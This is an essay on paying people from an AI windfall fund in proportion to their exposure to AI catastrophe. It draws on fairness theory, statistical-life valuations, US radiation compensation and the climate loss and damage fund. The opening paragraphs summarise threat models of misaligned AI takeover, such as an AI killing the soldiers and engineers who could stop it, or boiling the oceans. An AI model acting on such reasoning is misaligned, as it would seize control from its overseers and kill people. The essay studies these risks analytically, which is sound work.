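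The best reason to expect survivors even after a complete AI takeover is that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. Ryan Greenblatt makes this argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimating that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. An AI that cared even slightly about people might therefore keep them alive. It might also spare them because it expected a reward from some other powerful being, such as an alien civilisation.

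If misaligned AI takes over, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25% and thinks about half of all people would die on average. Many of the deaths could happen during the takeover, because a weaker AI might have to kill more people to win. It would have most reason to kill those who could stop it, such as soldiers, officials and engineers. People on a remote island might be safer because they could do little to stop it.

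An AI with a slight preference for keeping people alive might still destroy the places where they live. Greenblatt thinks such an AI might boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter. The AI would then decide who got in, so owning a bunker would make no difference.

A reader replied that the chance of an AI caring even a little was no more than 10% to 15%. Much of the disagreement is over this probability, because Greenblatt accepts that an AI with complete power and no reason to spare people would end up killing everyone.

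John Clark Levin (2026) doubts that an AI would kill billions and leave the rest alone. If the oceans began to heat up, people would fight back, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. He compares the possible outcomes to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He estimates a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or keeps only a tiny number in something like a zoo, and an 8% chance of anything in between.

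By these estimates, even a refuge that protected people in every takeover short of extinction would remove only part of their risk. On Greenblatt's figures, it would cut a person's chance of dying in a takeover from about 51% to 25%. Levin's figures cover all outcomes of superintelligence, including those in which no AI takes over. If half of humanity died in his middle cases, the refuge would reduce a person's risk of dying only from about 33% to 29%.

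## What shares in proportion to exposure would look like

A fund that paid people for bearing risk would pay a farmer in Vanuatu less than an office worker in a city that an enemy might bomb. The most direct way to divide the fund is to give each person an exposure-proportional share, which is their exposure divided by the total exposure of everyone with a claim. Someone with a millionth of the total exposure would get a millionth of the money.

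### Dividing a fund of 100

In the invented example used earlier, a survivable catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and would kill 2% of the safer group and 30% of the more exposed group. This time the two groups are equal in size and have a fund of 100 to divide between them.

| Chance of extinction | Exposure, safer group | Exposure, more exposed group | Safer group gets | More exposed group gets |
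|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 11 | 89 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 31 | 69 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 11.5% | 47 | 53 |

If the chance of extinction is 10%, proportional shares are so close to equal that finding out who is more exposed may not be worth the effort. At 0.1%, an equal split would give the safer group more than four times its proportional share.

Under this rule, each group gets a flat payment for the risk they share, plus a top-up for the risk that differs between them. When the chance of extinction is 1%, extinction accounts for 2 of the two groups' combined 3.6 percentage points of exposure. The flat payments therefore make up about 56% of the fund, or 28% for each group. The top-ups make up the other 44%, with nearly 42% of the fund going to the more exposed group and less than 3% to the safer one. The flat payments would make up 11% of the fund if the chance of extinction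 were 0.1%, and 93% if it were 10%.

In the illustrative windfall scheme described earlier, a firm would donate about $488 billion in 2060, or $49 each for ten billion people. If half of them were in each group and the chance of extinction were 1%, each person in the safer group would get about $30 and each person in the more exposed group about $68.

Dividing payments in proportion to exposure gives developers no reason to be careful, because everyone would still get the same amount if developers doubled every risk. To give them a reason, the total they pay would have to rise with the total risk they impose.

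### Fairness as proportion

The best defence of the rule draws on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. *Allocative fairness* (2025) describes this account as the starting point for recent work on how to share things out. Broome holds that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength". A claim, in his sense, is a reason for someone to receive a good because somebody owes it to them. A stranger might benefit greatly from a gift without having a claim to it.

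In *Treating Broome Fairly* (2017), Piller explains that the account starts from a simpler principle, that equal claims deserve equal treatment. If two people put the same work into producing something, each should get half. If one worked more, she should get more, but it would seem unfair for her to take everything. Sharing in proportion to the work avoids this.

Applied to AI, the argument is that developers owe something to the people they endanger, owe more to those they endanger more, and should divide the money accordingly. Broome's account supports only the last step. He left open what creates a claim, giving needs, rights and debts of gratitude as examples. Someone could accept his whole account of fairness and still deny that bearing a risk creates a claim, so the argument relies on the Risk Compensation Principle for that premise.

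Who counts as a claimant also matters. An AI firm's founders chose the risk, so it is hard to see why anyone should compensate them for it.

Broome did not want "proportion" taken too precisely. He insisted only that equal claims get equal satisfaction, stronger claims get more than weaker ones, and weaker claims get something. Giving the safer group 35 and the more exposed group 65 would meet these conditions about as well as giving them 31 and 69, but giving the safer group nothing would fail the last condition.

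Broome suggests that when people can't divide a good, they might hold a lottery that gives stronger claims better odds. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to always giving weaker claims something. If one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger, Hooker thinks it would be wrong to give the second person even one chance in a thousand. Piller replies that Broome's account doesn't recommend a lottery when claims are so unequal, because giving the medicine to the person with the stronger claim would be fairer.

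Money is divisible, so a windfall fund needs no lottery. Hooker's worry would still apply if the fund paid out before a catastrophe and the more exposed group could spend its money on staying alive. Every dollar that went to the safer group might then have saved someone in more danger instead.

### Debts and shares

On Broome's account, fairness concerns only how people fare compared with one another, so developers who paid out a total of $10 in the right proportions would have divided it perfectly fairly. Broome also thinks that people should get what they are owed, but he treats this as a separate moral requirement.

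In *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, Wintein and Heilmann (2024) argue that fairness depends on how much of what they are owed people receive, as well as on proportion. In one example, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. Paying them 5 and 15 would keep the right proportion, but paying them 10 and 30 is better because it uses all the money. Abram would still have a complaint, because he would be 10 short.

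In another example, Anna has spent one day a week on a project and Beta has spent three. The project turns out to be worth 20, so Anna's fair share is 5 and Beta's is 15. Anna has no complaint about getting only 5, because she had a claim to a share that depended on how much Beta had done, not to a fixed sum.

The claims of people endangered by AI could be debts, like Abram's, or shares, like Anna's. They are debts if developers owe each person a sum for the harm that person might suffer, and shares if developers owe everyone a "commensurate portion" of the benefits, as Bostrom and colleagues put it. The distinction makes no difference while the fund is too small to pay the debts, because both groups would get the same proportion of what they were owed.

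Whether these claims are debts or shares could make a large difference if AI made its owners enormously rich. Suppose developers owe 10 for every percentage point of exposure. If the safer group's exposure is 1.1 points and the more exposed group's is 2.5, both including a 1% chance of extinction, developers owe them 11 and 25. A fund of 100 would cover both debts and leave 64. Exposure gives nobody a further claim to that money, so developers might divide it equally, for totals of 43 and 57. If the claims were shares of the fund in proportion to exposure, the groups would get 31 and 69.

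### When to pay

Compensation is usually paid after a loss. *Compensation-based risk-sharing* (2025) describes funds whose members divide the money according to each member's share of the total losses. This works well for house fires because the owners and the fund usually survive. After an AI catastrophe, the victims might be dead and the firm that would have paid them might no longer exist.

Developers therefore have to pay people either before any catastrophe or in futures without one. People can spend early payments on protection, such as a stock of food or a move away from a likely target. But a windfall fund would probably have little money at that stage, because the largest profits would come only once advanced AI was in use.

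If the fund waits, it has to pay people for the danger they were in, even though nothing happened to them. Suppose a crisis over Taiwan nearly led to nuclear war but ended peacefully. People in Taipei would have faced a much greater risk than people in Montevideo, so they would have a claim to a larger payment. The firms paying the bill would have a reason to argue that there had never been much danger.

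Waiting also makes each payment slightly less valuable, because the recipient might not live to collect it. To give someone with a 2.5% chance of dying the same expected value as $100 today, the fund would have to promise her about $102.56. Correcting for this in the example with a 1% chance of extinction would move less than half a unit from the safer group to the more exposed one.

### Deaths, years or willingness to pay

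So far, exposure has meant the chance of death. Measuring it by years of life lost, or by how much people would pay to be safer, can reverse the result. The table keeps the chance of extinction at 1% and adds invented differences in age and income.

| What the fund counts | Safer group gets | More exposed group gets |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of death | 31 | 69 |
| Years lost, if the safer group has 60 years left and the more exposed group 15 | 64 | 36 |
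| Years lost, if the safer group has 15 years left and the more exposed group 60 | 10 | 90 |
| Willingness to pay, if the safer group is richer and values safety ten times as highly | 81 | 19 |

Of these methods, only counting chances of death treats extinction as an equal loss for everybody. If a 20-year-old has 60 years left and a 70-year-old has 15, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 0.6 years for the younger person and 0.15 for the older one. A fund that counted years would pay the younger person four times as much for the same risk of death.

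Broome's account can't settle which method is right, a point Piller makes about scarce medical treatment. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have a stronger claim than the old, but if sick people have a claim to treatment, age makes no difference. If developers owed people compensation for the years of life they could lose, the girl in Azerbaijan would get more than her grandmother, but the two would get the same if developers owed it for putting someone in mortal danger without asking.

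### How much the old have to lose

The fourfold gap between young and old assumes ordinary lifespans. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers what would happen if superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At that age, people in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. Someone whose risk stayed that low could expect to live about another 1,400 years. A 70-year-old who received the treatment would have as much time left as a 20-year-old, so shares based on remaining years would be equal.

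But compensation usually compares people's situation with what it would have been without the harmful act. If developers had never built superintelligence, nobody would have 1,400 years to lose. That favours measuring losses by ordinary lifespans, and so paying the young more.

The same comparison would also credit developers with the chance of a much longer life. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and 1,400 if it is launched and they survive. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. He concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and are less able to wait.

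Bostrom's calculation considers only people alive today. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Even if Bostrom is right, people who gain on average from a gamble can still have a complaint against someone who forced them to take it and kept most of the winnings.

Age could also affect how much priority someone should get. Bostrom compares several ways of deciding who is worse off. One counts the years people have already lived, which makes the young worse off. He rejects this with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he thinks their claims are equally strong, or that the 20-year-old's may be stronger because she has less time left.

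Another idea is that a life is complete at about 70, so later years add little. On that view, a fund might pay a healthy 75-year-old almost nothing for the risk of extinction. Bostrom thinks this idea is popular mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. But even now, old people often value their lives highly. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

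Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, because their life expectancy is so much lower. A fund that counted remaining years of life would therefore tend to pay rich countries more per person for the risk of extinction, though it would pay the girl in Azerbaijan more than most adults anywhere.

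### Putting a price on risk

Governments often need to compare safety with money, for example when they decide whether a crash barrier is worth its cost. They use the value of a statistical life, which measures how much of their own income people would give up for a small reduction in risk (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019, *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*). If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. None of them would accept that sum in exchange for their life.

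*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this figure, which US agencies use for an average American, to AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than the roughly $85,000 that the United States produces per person in a year. The $10 million covers all the years a person has left, and Jones points out that it is only about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive, $100,000 is $5,000 to $10,000 a year.

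The value of a life can also depend on age. Jones starts with a 40-year-old who has 40 years left. If the danger comes in ten years, she will have only 30 years left, so he reduces the value of her life from $10 million to $7.5 million. Applied across ages, the same method would value the life of the 20-year-old with 60 years left at $15 million and that of the 70-year-old with 15 years left at $3.75 million.

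Income makes a much larger difference. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) estimates an average value of $107,000 in low-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income ones. Its estimates for individual countries range from $45,000 to $18.3 million. A fund that used the averages would pay a person in a rich country about 60 times as much as a person in a poor one for the same chance of extinction.

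Putting a lower value on each life in poor countries makes sense when people there have to pay for their own safety. If a village spent money as though each life were worth $10 million, it might have nothing left for food or schools. But AI firms would pay for a windfall fund, so the villagers' poverty is no reason to put a lower value on the danger to them.

Arguments for giving richer people more money to make up for a loss don't apply if people have a claim to a share of the profits. Beta did not deserve more of the project's value than her work had earned just because she was used to expensive holidays. One such argument is that a dollar does a rich person less good. If a rich person needs ten times as much money to get the same benefit, compensating both groups equally in terms of wellbeing would mean giving the safer, richer group 81, just as willingness to pay does. Courts also often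 award more for the death of a high earner, because the family has lost more income.

A fund could avoid the problem by using the same value for every life. It would then multiply everyone's exposure by the same number, so the shares would stay at 31 and 69.

Jones calculated how much society should spend on reducing the risk, not on compensating people for it. A rough version of his calculation supports spending at least 1.8% of national income a year. In his central case, the best amount is 15.8%, even if society gives no weight to future generations. He assumes that this spending would make AI safer, and the results depend heavily on how much safer.

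His approach suggests that people might prefer safety to cash. An American whose life is valued at $10 million should prefer a 5-in-a-million reduction in her risk of death to a $49 payment. At the average value of a life in low-income countries, the reduction would have to be about 1 in 2,200. If firms could lower the chance of extinction by more than that for $488 billion, even people in poor countries would typically gain more from the spending than from the payment.

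### People who paid for their own protection

Suppose two neighbours live near a likely target. One spends $5,000 on a basement shelter and stored food, and the other spends the same amount on a holiday. Under the proportional rule, the careful neighbour gets a smaller payment because she is safer, even though she had to pay for that safety herself because of a danger other people created.

The fund could refund the cost of her shelter before dividing the rest. Under Wintein and Heilmann's distinction, the refund is a debt of a fixed amount, while the remaining money is something to share. If the safer group had spent 20 on protection and extinction had a 1% chance, the fund would first pay that group 20 and then divide the other 80 in proportion to exposure, leaving the safer group with 44 and the more exposed group with 56.

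A refund should cover only reasonable costs people took on because of AI. Otherwise the fund might have to pay for luxuries in a billionaire's bunker. Swiss households would have a weak claim for the cost of shelters they built because of the Cold War. New Zealanders would get no refund for living on remote islands, since most did not pay extra to be there.

Paying both neighbours for the risk they would face without protection would be simpler, but someone in an excellent shelter would then receive as much as if he had none, leaving less for people who could not afford one.

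### Poverty as a separate claim

Poor people may have a claim to some of the windfall because they are poor. If poverty also makes them more exposed, paying them for their exposure too may seem to count the same disadvantage twice.

The claims from risk and from need have different grounds, though, and Broome allows that a claim can result from several influences. If two equally poor farmers faced very different risks because one lived beside a missile silo, a payment for risk would distinguish between them. A payment for need would distinguish between two nurses who were equally exposed but had very different savings. Someone who is both poor and in danger has two complaints, just as a person owed both wages and damages should get both.

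Bostrom similarly distinguishes two possible reasons for giving $100 to a poor person rather than a rich one. The money might do her more good. Even if it did them equal good, there could be a reason to favour her because her life is going worse overall. Neither reason depends on anyone having put her at risk.

Payments for need can lead to double counting if they also reduce exposure. Suppose the more exposed group is poor, and the fund gives it enough for food and medical care before any catastrophe. If this cut the group's death rate in the catastrophe from 30% to 20%, its exposure would fall from 2.5% to 2%, assuming a 1% chance of extinction. Its proportional share of the remaining money should then fall from 69% to about 65%, because the fund would otherwise compensate the group for risk it had already removed.

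Basing payments only on poverty would be easier, but it might give nothing to people who are well off and in great danger, such as residents of a rich city near a military base. They would still have a claim under the Risk Compensation Principle.

### Paying people to stay in danger

Paying people more for being in danger may give some of them less reason to reduce the danger, which insurers call moral hazard. Members of the loss-sharing funds in *Compensation-based risk-sharing* have an incentive to exaggerate or invent losses. In a fund that paid for exposure, people might exaggerate their risk.

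How many people would do this depends on the size of the payments. In the scheme with an average payment of $49 and a 1% chance of extinction, a person in the more exposed group gets about $38 more than one in the safer group, but her chance of dying is 1.4 percentage points higher. That trade would be worthwhile only for someone who valued her life at less than about $2,700, far below the lowest national figure that Viscusi and Masterman estimated. Even if the fund paid every year, the extra money would take about 17 years to add up to what a typical person in the country with that lowest figure would pay to avoid the added risk.

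A much larger windfall would change this. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy rich enough to give everyone $40,000 a year. If the fund divided that much money by exposure, each person in the more exposed group would get about $31,000 a year more than each person in the safer group. Anyone who valued a life at less than about $2.2 million would be tempted to stay in danger for one year's difference. That threshold is well above the average value that Viscusi and Masterman found in upper-middle-income countries, so many people might reasonably decide to stay, although they would also value their lives more highly if they became that rich.

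Governments could be tempted by much smaller sums, because the officials who collected the money might not be in danger themselves. A government that received payments on behalf of its citizens could lose revenue by building shelters or improving its hospitals. Paying citizens directly would help, and so would fixing each person's share before announcing the scheme.

Insurers reduce moral hazard by making customers pay part of each loss or giving discounts to those who make no claims. A windfall fund could similarly count only half of everyone's risk from survivable catastrophes. In the example with a 1% chance of extinction, this would change the division from 31 and 69 to 37.5 and 62.5. The fund could also pay people a bonus for making themselves safer. But cutting the top-up would be unfair to people who can't reduce their risk, such as families who live near a target and can't afford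 to move.

Sometimes it is good to give people a reason to stay in danger. In a pandemic, nurses and power-station operators have a claim to extra money because they bear more of the risk, and the money might also persuade enough of them to keep working.

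## Whether exposure can be measured well enough to pay by it

To pay people in proportion to their exposure, a fund would need to know how likely each AI catastrophe is and how likely each person is to die in it. Nobody has data on how likely the catastrophes are, and the data on who would die in them are patchy. Governments have had similarly poor information when they tried to pay compensation for other dangers, including fallout from nuclear tests and damage from climate change.

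### What a fund would have to know

| What the fund needs | Best evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction, and of each catastrophe with survivors | Forecasts | Opinion |
| Who would die in a pandemic | Death records from 1918 and COVID-19 | Data, though not from an attack |
| Who would starve after a nuclear war | Simulated harvests | A model that depends on a disputed amount of soot |
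| Who would die in a long power failure | A few long blackouts, mostly after storms | A little data |
| Which places an enemy would attack | Maps of bases, cities and data centres | Data on the targets, guesswork about the choice |
| Who would die if an AI turned hostile | Arguments about what the AI would want | Neither data nor much expert forecasting |

Without knowing the chances in the first row, a fund often couldn't tell which of two people was more exposed. Suppose a pandemic would kill 8% of the people in a poor village and 2% of those in a rich city, while a war would kill 5% in the village and 40% in the city. If the pandemic has a 4% chance and the war has a 1% chance, the villager's exposure is 0.37% and the city dweller's is 0.48%. If the chance of war is 0.5% instead, the villager is more exposed, at about 0.35% against 0.28%. Forecasters disagree about the chance of catastrophe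 by much more than a factor of two.

The data on who dies also describe places better than individuals. A fund can't learn from a national death rate whether a particular woman in Lesotho is a nurse or lives alone on a farm.

### Paying by county line

The United States has paid people for radiation exposure since 1990 without measuring most people's doses. It exploded 101 atomic weapons above ground in New Mexico and Nevada between 1945 and 1962, and the wind carried fallout over nearby towns and farms. U.S. Congress' *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2025), the current text of the law, calls the payments "partial restitution" for burdens people bore for the whole nation.

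The Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026) describes four groups who can claim compensation. Claimants must have had one of the listed illnesses, mostly cancers, or be a close relative of someone who did.

| Group | Where, when or how they were exposed | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | A year in a listed part of Arizona, Idaho, Nevada, New Mexico or Utah during the testing period, or the whole of July 1962 | $100,000 |
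| Onsite participants | Took part in an above-ground test | $100,000 |
| Uranium workers | Usually a year's work in one of 11 states between 1942 and 1990 | $100,000 |
| People who lived near waste from the wartime bomb programme | Two years since 1949 in listed postal areas of Alaska, Kentucky, Missouri or Tennessee | At least $50,000, or $25,000 to survivors |

Claimants don't have to prove that radiation made them ill, according to the Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*. They could rarely prove it, because doctors usually can't tell a cancer that fallout caused from one that would have happened anyway. The rule means the payment hardly depends on the size of the risk. Someone who lived in Utah for one year of the tests gets the same $100,000 as someone who lived there for ten. Only miners can qualify by a measured dose instead of a period of time, and a higher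 dose doesn't increase their payment.

Unlike a fund based on the Risk Compensation Principle, RECA pays nothing to people who faced the danger and stayed healthy. Waiting to see who falls ill keeps the number of claimants manageable, but an AI fund would have to pay before the harm occurred.

Simple rules have let the government handle a large number of claims. By 24 August 2026 it had approved 51,994 claims, worth about $3.4 billion, and denied 14,522, while another 41,152 were pending. Among the claims it had decided, it denied 41% of those from onsite participants but only one of 5,171 from people who had lived near the waste. Proving an address is probably easier than proving what someone did at a weapons test, although officials may also have dealt with the easiest waste claims first.

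### The people outside the line

Where Congress drew the boundaries mattered more than how officials applied them. The first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, but people who had lived nearby could not claim compensation as downwinders until 2025.

The programme closed to new claims in June 2024. In July 2025 Congress revived it until the end of 2027 and added New Mexico, the rest of Utah, all of Idaho and the areas near the waste sites. Congress also moved the cutoff for eligible uranium work from 1971 to 1990. Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) reports that payments rose from $50,000 to $100,000 for downwinders and from $75,000 to $100,000 for onsite participants.

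The Union of Concerned Scientists' *After Decades, Relief for Some Harmed by the Nuclear Weapons Industry* cites a congressional source's estimate that 125,000 people whom the law had originally left out would now receive money. *Congress restores 'Downwinder' funds, expands eligibility* reports that the programme had paid 42,579 claimants by July 2025. If the estimate is right, the programme left out almost three times as many people as it paid over 35 years.

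The new boundaries are also disputed. govinfo's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* lists a bill that a member of Congress introduced 19 days after the law took effect, to add more postal areas near the waste sites. Rep. Moylan's office's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) describes another bill, which would add Guam, Colorado, Montana and the rest of Nevada and Arizona. The current law covers all of Idaho but excludes Las Vegas, which is about 65 miles from the Nevada test site. Because wind carries fallout, neither distance alone nor state borders are a good guide to where it lands.

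The largest US test, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, released about 200 times as much energy as the largest above-ground test in Nevada. The Act bars claims by Marshall Islanders that are covered by a separate agreement between the two countries. An AI fund run by a government that answered only to its own voters would have the same problem on a larger scale, because the girl in Azerbaijan has no member of Congress to introduce a bill for her.

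### Ranking countries by vulnerability

Climate funds have to compare whole countries, and the ranking depends on what they count. The 2022 floods in Pakistan affected 33 million people, about one in seven. In 2017, Hurricane Maria struck Dominica, a Caribbean island of about 70,000 people, and cost it more than twice its yearly output. Pakistan's disaster affected hundreds of times more people, but Dominica's was far worse relative to the size of the country.

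An index usually combines several such measures, so the ranking also depends on the method of combining them. In this invented example, experts scored three countries from 0 to 100 on how often storms and floods hit them and on how badly they cope. The last three columns show the combined scores under three reasonable methods, with the highest score in bold.

| Country | In the path | Copes badly | 70% path, 30% coping | 30% path, 70% coping | The two multiplied, divided by 100 |
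|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run island | 90 | 30 | **72** | 48 | 27 |
| Poor inland country | 40 | 85 | 54 | **72** | 34 |
| Middling coastal country | 65 | 60 | 64 | 62 | **39** |

Each method puts a different country first, even though nobody disputes the underlying scores. Multiplying the scores fits how disaster researchers think about risk, but a government that came last under that method could reasonably argue for another. The choice of method also affects rankings based on actual deaths, as the age-adjusted ranking for COVID-19 showed.

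### How the loss and damage fund divides its money

The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage, the newest international climate fund, has so far avoided ranking countries. Governments agreed in 2022 to create it to help developing countries deal with harm that climate change has already done. Its rules require the board to consider countries' needs, the scale of a disaster relative to a country's ability to respond, and the likely cost of rebuilding. The rules also note that data may be scarce for some countries. In March 2025, a paper for the board proposed leaving vulnerability indices and formulas for a later phase.

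The board instead reserved at least half of the first $250 million for the least developed countries and small island developing states. Rich countries wanted a firm minimum, while most developing countries wanted a looser target, according to e-mc2.gr's *Loss and damage fund to hand out $250 million in initial phase*. Third World Network reports that the dispute over even this rule nearly prevented a decision.

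Climate Analytics (2025) points out that the two groups make up 49% of the eligible countries. The minimum is therefore close to an equal split by country, but it is very unequal per person because the two groups have only about a sixth of the developing world's people. Group membership is also only a rough guide to danger. Pakistan belongs to neither group, while the United Nations counts Singapore as a small island developing state.

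By the end of June 2026, countries had submitted 176 requests worth $2.8 billion, about 11 times the money on offer. The board had planned to consider the first four requests in July but put off its decision until a meeting on 15–18 December (Hong, 2026, *Loss and damage fund board meeting reveals friction over World Bank role*). It set aside another $92 million for a first package and asked staff to choose projects that would test different ways of working. According to SLYCAN Trust's *Key Outcomes of the 8th meeting of the Board of the Fund*, the choice must also respect the 50% minimum, balance regions and avoid giving too much to any one country. The board member for the Cook Islands worried that money would go to whoever applied first.

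These rules are sensible for a pilot, but none of them directs money to the people most at risk. A very vulnerable country may have too few officials to write a good application. The fund has a scheme to help countries prepare, with the same limit of $250,000 a year for every country.

Disasters also happen outside the normal period for requests. After floods in Nepal and China in August 2026, the board held an emergency meeting and provisionally set aside $21.6 million to test accepting a request outside that period, according to Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*. Climate Funds Update (2026) reported in March that the board still had to agree on how to allocate money in the long term.

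### Four ways to divide an AI fund

An AI fund could pay everyone the same, sort people into a few broad tiers, pay a flat sum with a top-up for people who are plainly more exposed, or score each person's exposure.

| Design | Most likely error | Cost | Lobbying | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Underpays the more exposed | Lowest | Little, except over the total | Proof of identity |
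| Broad tiers | Wrong for people near a boundary or unlike their neighbours | Low | Heavy, over the boundaries | Identity and address |
| Flat sum with top-up | Misses people whose danger is hard to see | Low for most people | Over who gets the top-up | Address or job, for top-ups only |
| Individual scores | Large mistakes about individuals | Highest | Over the formula | Health, job, home and savings |

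The cost of assessing exposure matters most if the payments are small. In the scheme that would pay ten billion people about $49 each, spending $10 to assess each person would use up a fifth of the money. If the windfall were large enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year, $10 would hardly matter. Even equal shares require checking that each person exists and collects only once, which is difficult where many people have no identity papers.

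How hard people lobby over a boundary depends on how much those who can move it would gain. In the earlier example, the two groups' payments differ by about $38 a person. Few individuals would lobby over that amount, but a government with 100 million citizens could gain about $3.8 billion by getting them all into the higher tier, and could afford to hire epidemiologists to argue its case. Scoring people individually would not end the lobbying, because governments and professions would argue over the formula instead.

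A flat sum with a top-up for people who are plainly more exposed would make the boundaries less harsh. Someone who just missed the top-up would still get the flat sum, while someone just outside RECA's boundary gets nothing. The top-up could go to nurses during an outbreak, or to people who live beside a large data centre far from any other target. People who live beside data centres are easy to identify, but strikes on data centres would add little to the worldwide death toll. Far more people could die in poor countries that import grain, and their danger depends on the disputed soot estimates. A top-up limited to obvious cases could therefore miss most of the inequality in risk.

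Scoring individuals would require the most intrusive information. The fund would have to know who relied on a ventilator, who lived alone and who had stored food. Thieves would want that list, and a government might want it to find out which of its critics were easiest to hurt. A person's score would also go out of date whenever they moved or changed jobs.

### Why uncertainty favours equal shares

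If a score is unreliable, the fund shouldn't take it at face value. A very high score probably belongs to someone who is more exposed than average and whose score also happens to be too high. Statisticians therefore pull noisy estimates towards the average:

> Best estimate = average + *w* × (score − average), where *w* = *S*² / (*S*² + *N*²)

*S* is the typical difference between people's true exposure and the average, and *N* is the typical error in the scores. Both are standard deviations. Suppose the average exposure is 2%, *S* is 0.5 percentage points and *N* is 1 point. Then *w* is 0.2, and the best estimate for someone with a score of 4% is only 2.4%. As *N* grows, *w* approaches zero and everyone's estimate approaches the average, so the shares become nearly equal.

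The next table compares the typical error, in percentage points of exposure, from three ways of paying people. *S* is 0.5 points throughout.

| Typical error in the scores | Equal shares | Scores at face value | Scores pulled towards the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

In the bottom row, paying by the raw scores is twice as inaccurate as paying equal shares. Paying by adjusted scores is always more accurate than paying equal shares, but in that row the improvement is only about a tenth, which may not justify the cost and the loss of privacy. To adjust the scores, the fund would also have to know how inaccurate they were, which it could hardly check before a catastrophe.

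Uncertainty about extinction has a similar effect. In the earlier example, the safer and more exposed groups would get 11 and 89 out of 100 if the chance of extinction were 0.1%, and 47 and 53 if it were 10%. Suppose the fund's managers think those two chances are equally likely to be right. Each group's exposure then depends on the average chance of extinction, 5.05%, which gives a division of 44 and 56. Averaging the two divisions instead would give 29 and 71, which is wrong because the higher forecast implies far more risk and should count for more. This effect is weaker if people who give extinction a higher chance also expect more catastrophes with survivors, as they did in the 2022 tournament.

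### Who pays for the errors

Equal shares also produce errors, and these always favor the less exposed group. When the chance of extinction is 1%, the more exposed group should get 69 out of 100 under the proportional rule. An equal split gives it 50, which is more than a quarter less than it is due. If that group is mostly poor, the fund underpays the poor every time. Random errors in individual scores would be unfair to particular people, but a village of a thousand would still get roughly the right total.

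This reply also weakens the statistical argument, because the fund can pull people's scores towards their country's average instead of the world average. If the fund knows that a country's average exposure is 2.5%, a person there with a score of 4% gets an estimate of 2.8% instead of 2.4%, with the same value of *w*. Random errors largely cancel out across a country, so the fund can know a group's average quite well even if it knows little about each member. This supports using broad tiers, or a top-up that goes to whole groups.

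Errors that affect a whole country don't cancel out, though. If the soot estimates are wrong, they are wrong for everyone in Egypt. Tiers can therefore overpay or underpay a whole group, just as equal shares can, and people in New Mexico were in the wrong tier for 35 years.

Whether equal shares would underpay the poor depends on which catastrophes are likely. Poorer places did worse in the 1918 influenza pandemic, and weak hospitals and power grids would probably lead to more deaths in many other disasters. But the first bombs of a war between great powers would fall largely on richer people, and nobody knows who would survive an attack by a hostile AI. A fund that used poverty to measure risk would underpay residents of Taipei, who are fairly rich but exposed to such a war, as consistently as equal shares might underpay residents of Lesotho. All these errors get smaller as extinction becomes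 more likely, because extinction would kill rich and poor alike.

The same error can also harm one person more than another. In the $49 scheme, with a 1% chance of extinction, equal shares would cost each person in the more exposed group about $19. A banker in Taipei would not notice the loss, but a farmer in Lesotho might have spent it on a month's food. If a fund can't tell which of them is in more danger, it would do less harm by erring in the farmer's favour, although this would be because he is poor, not because he is more at risk.
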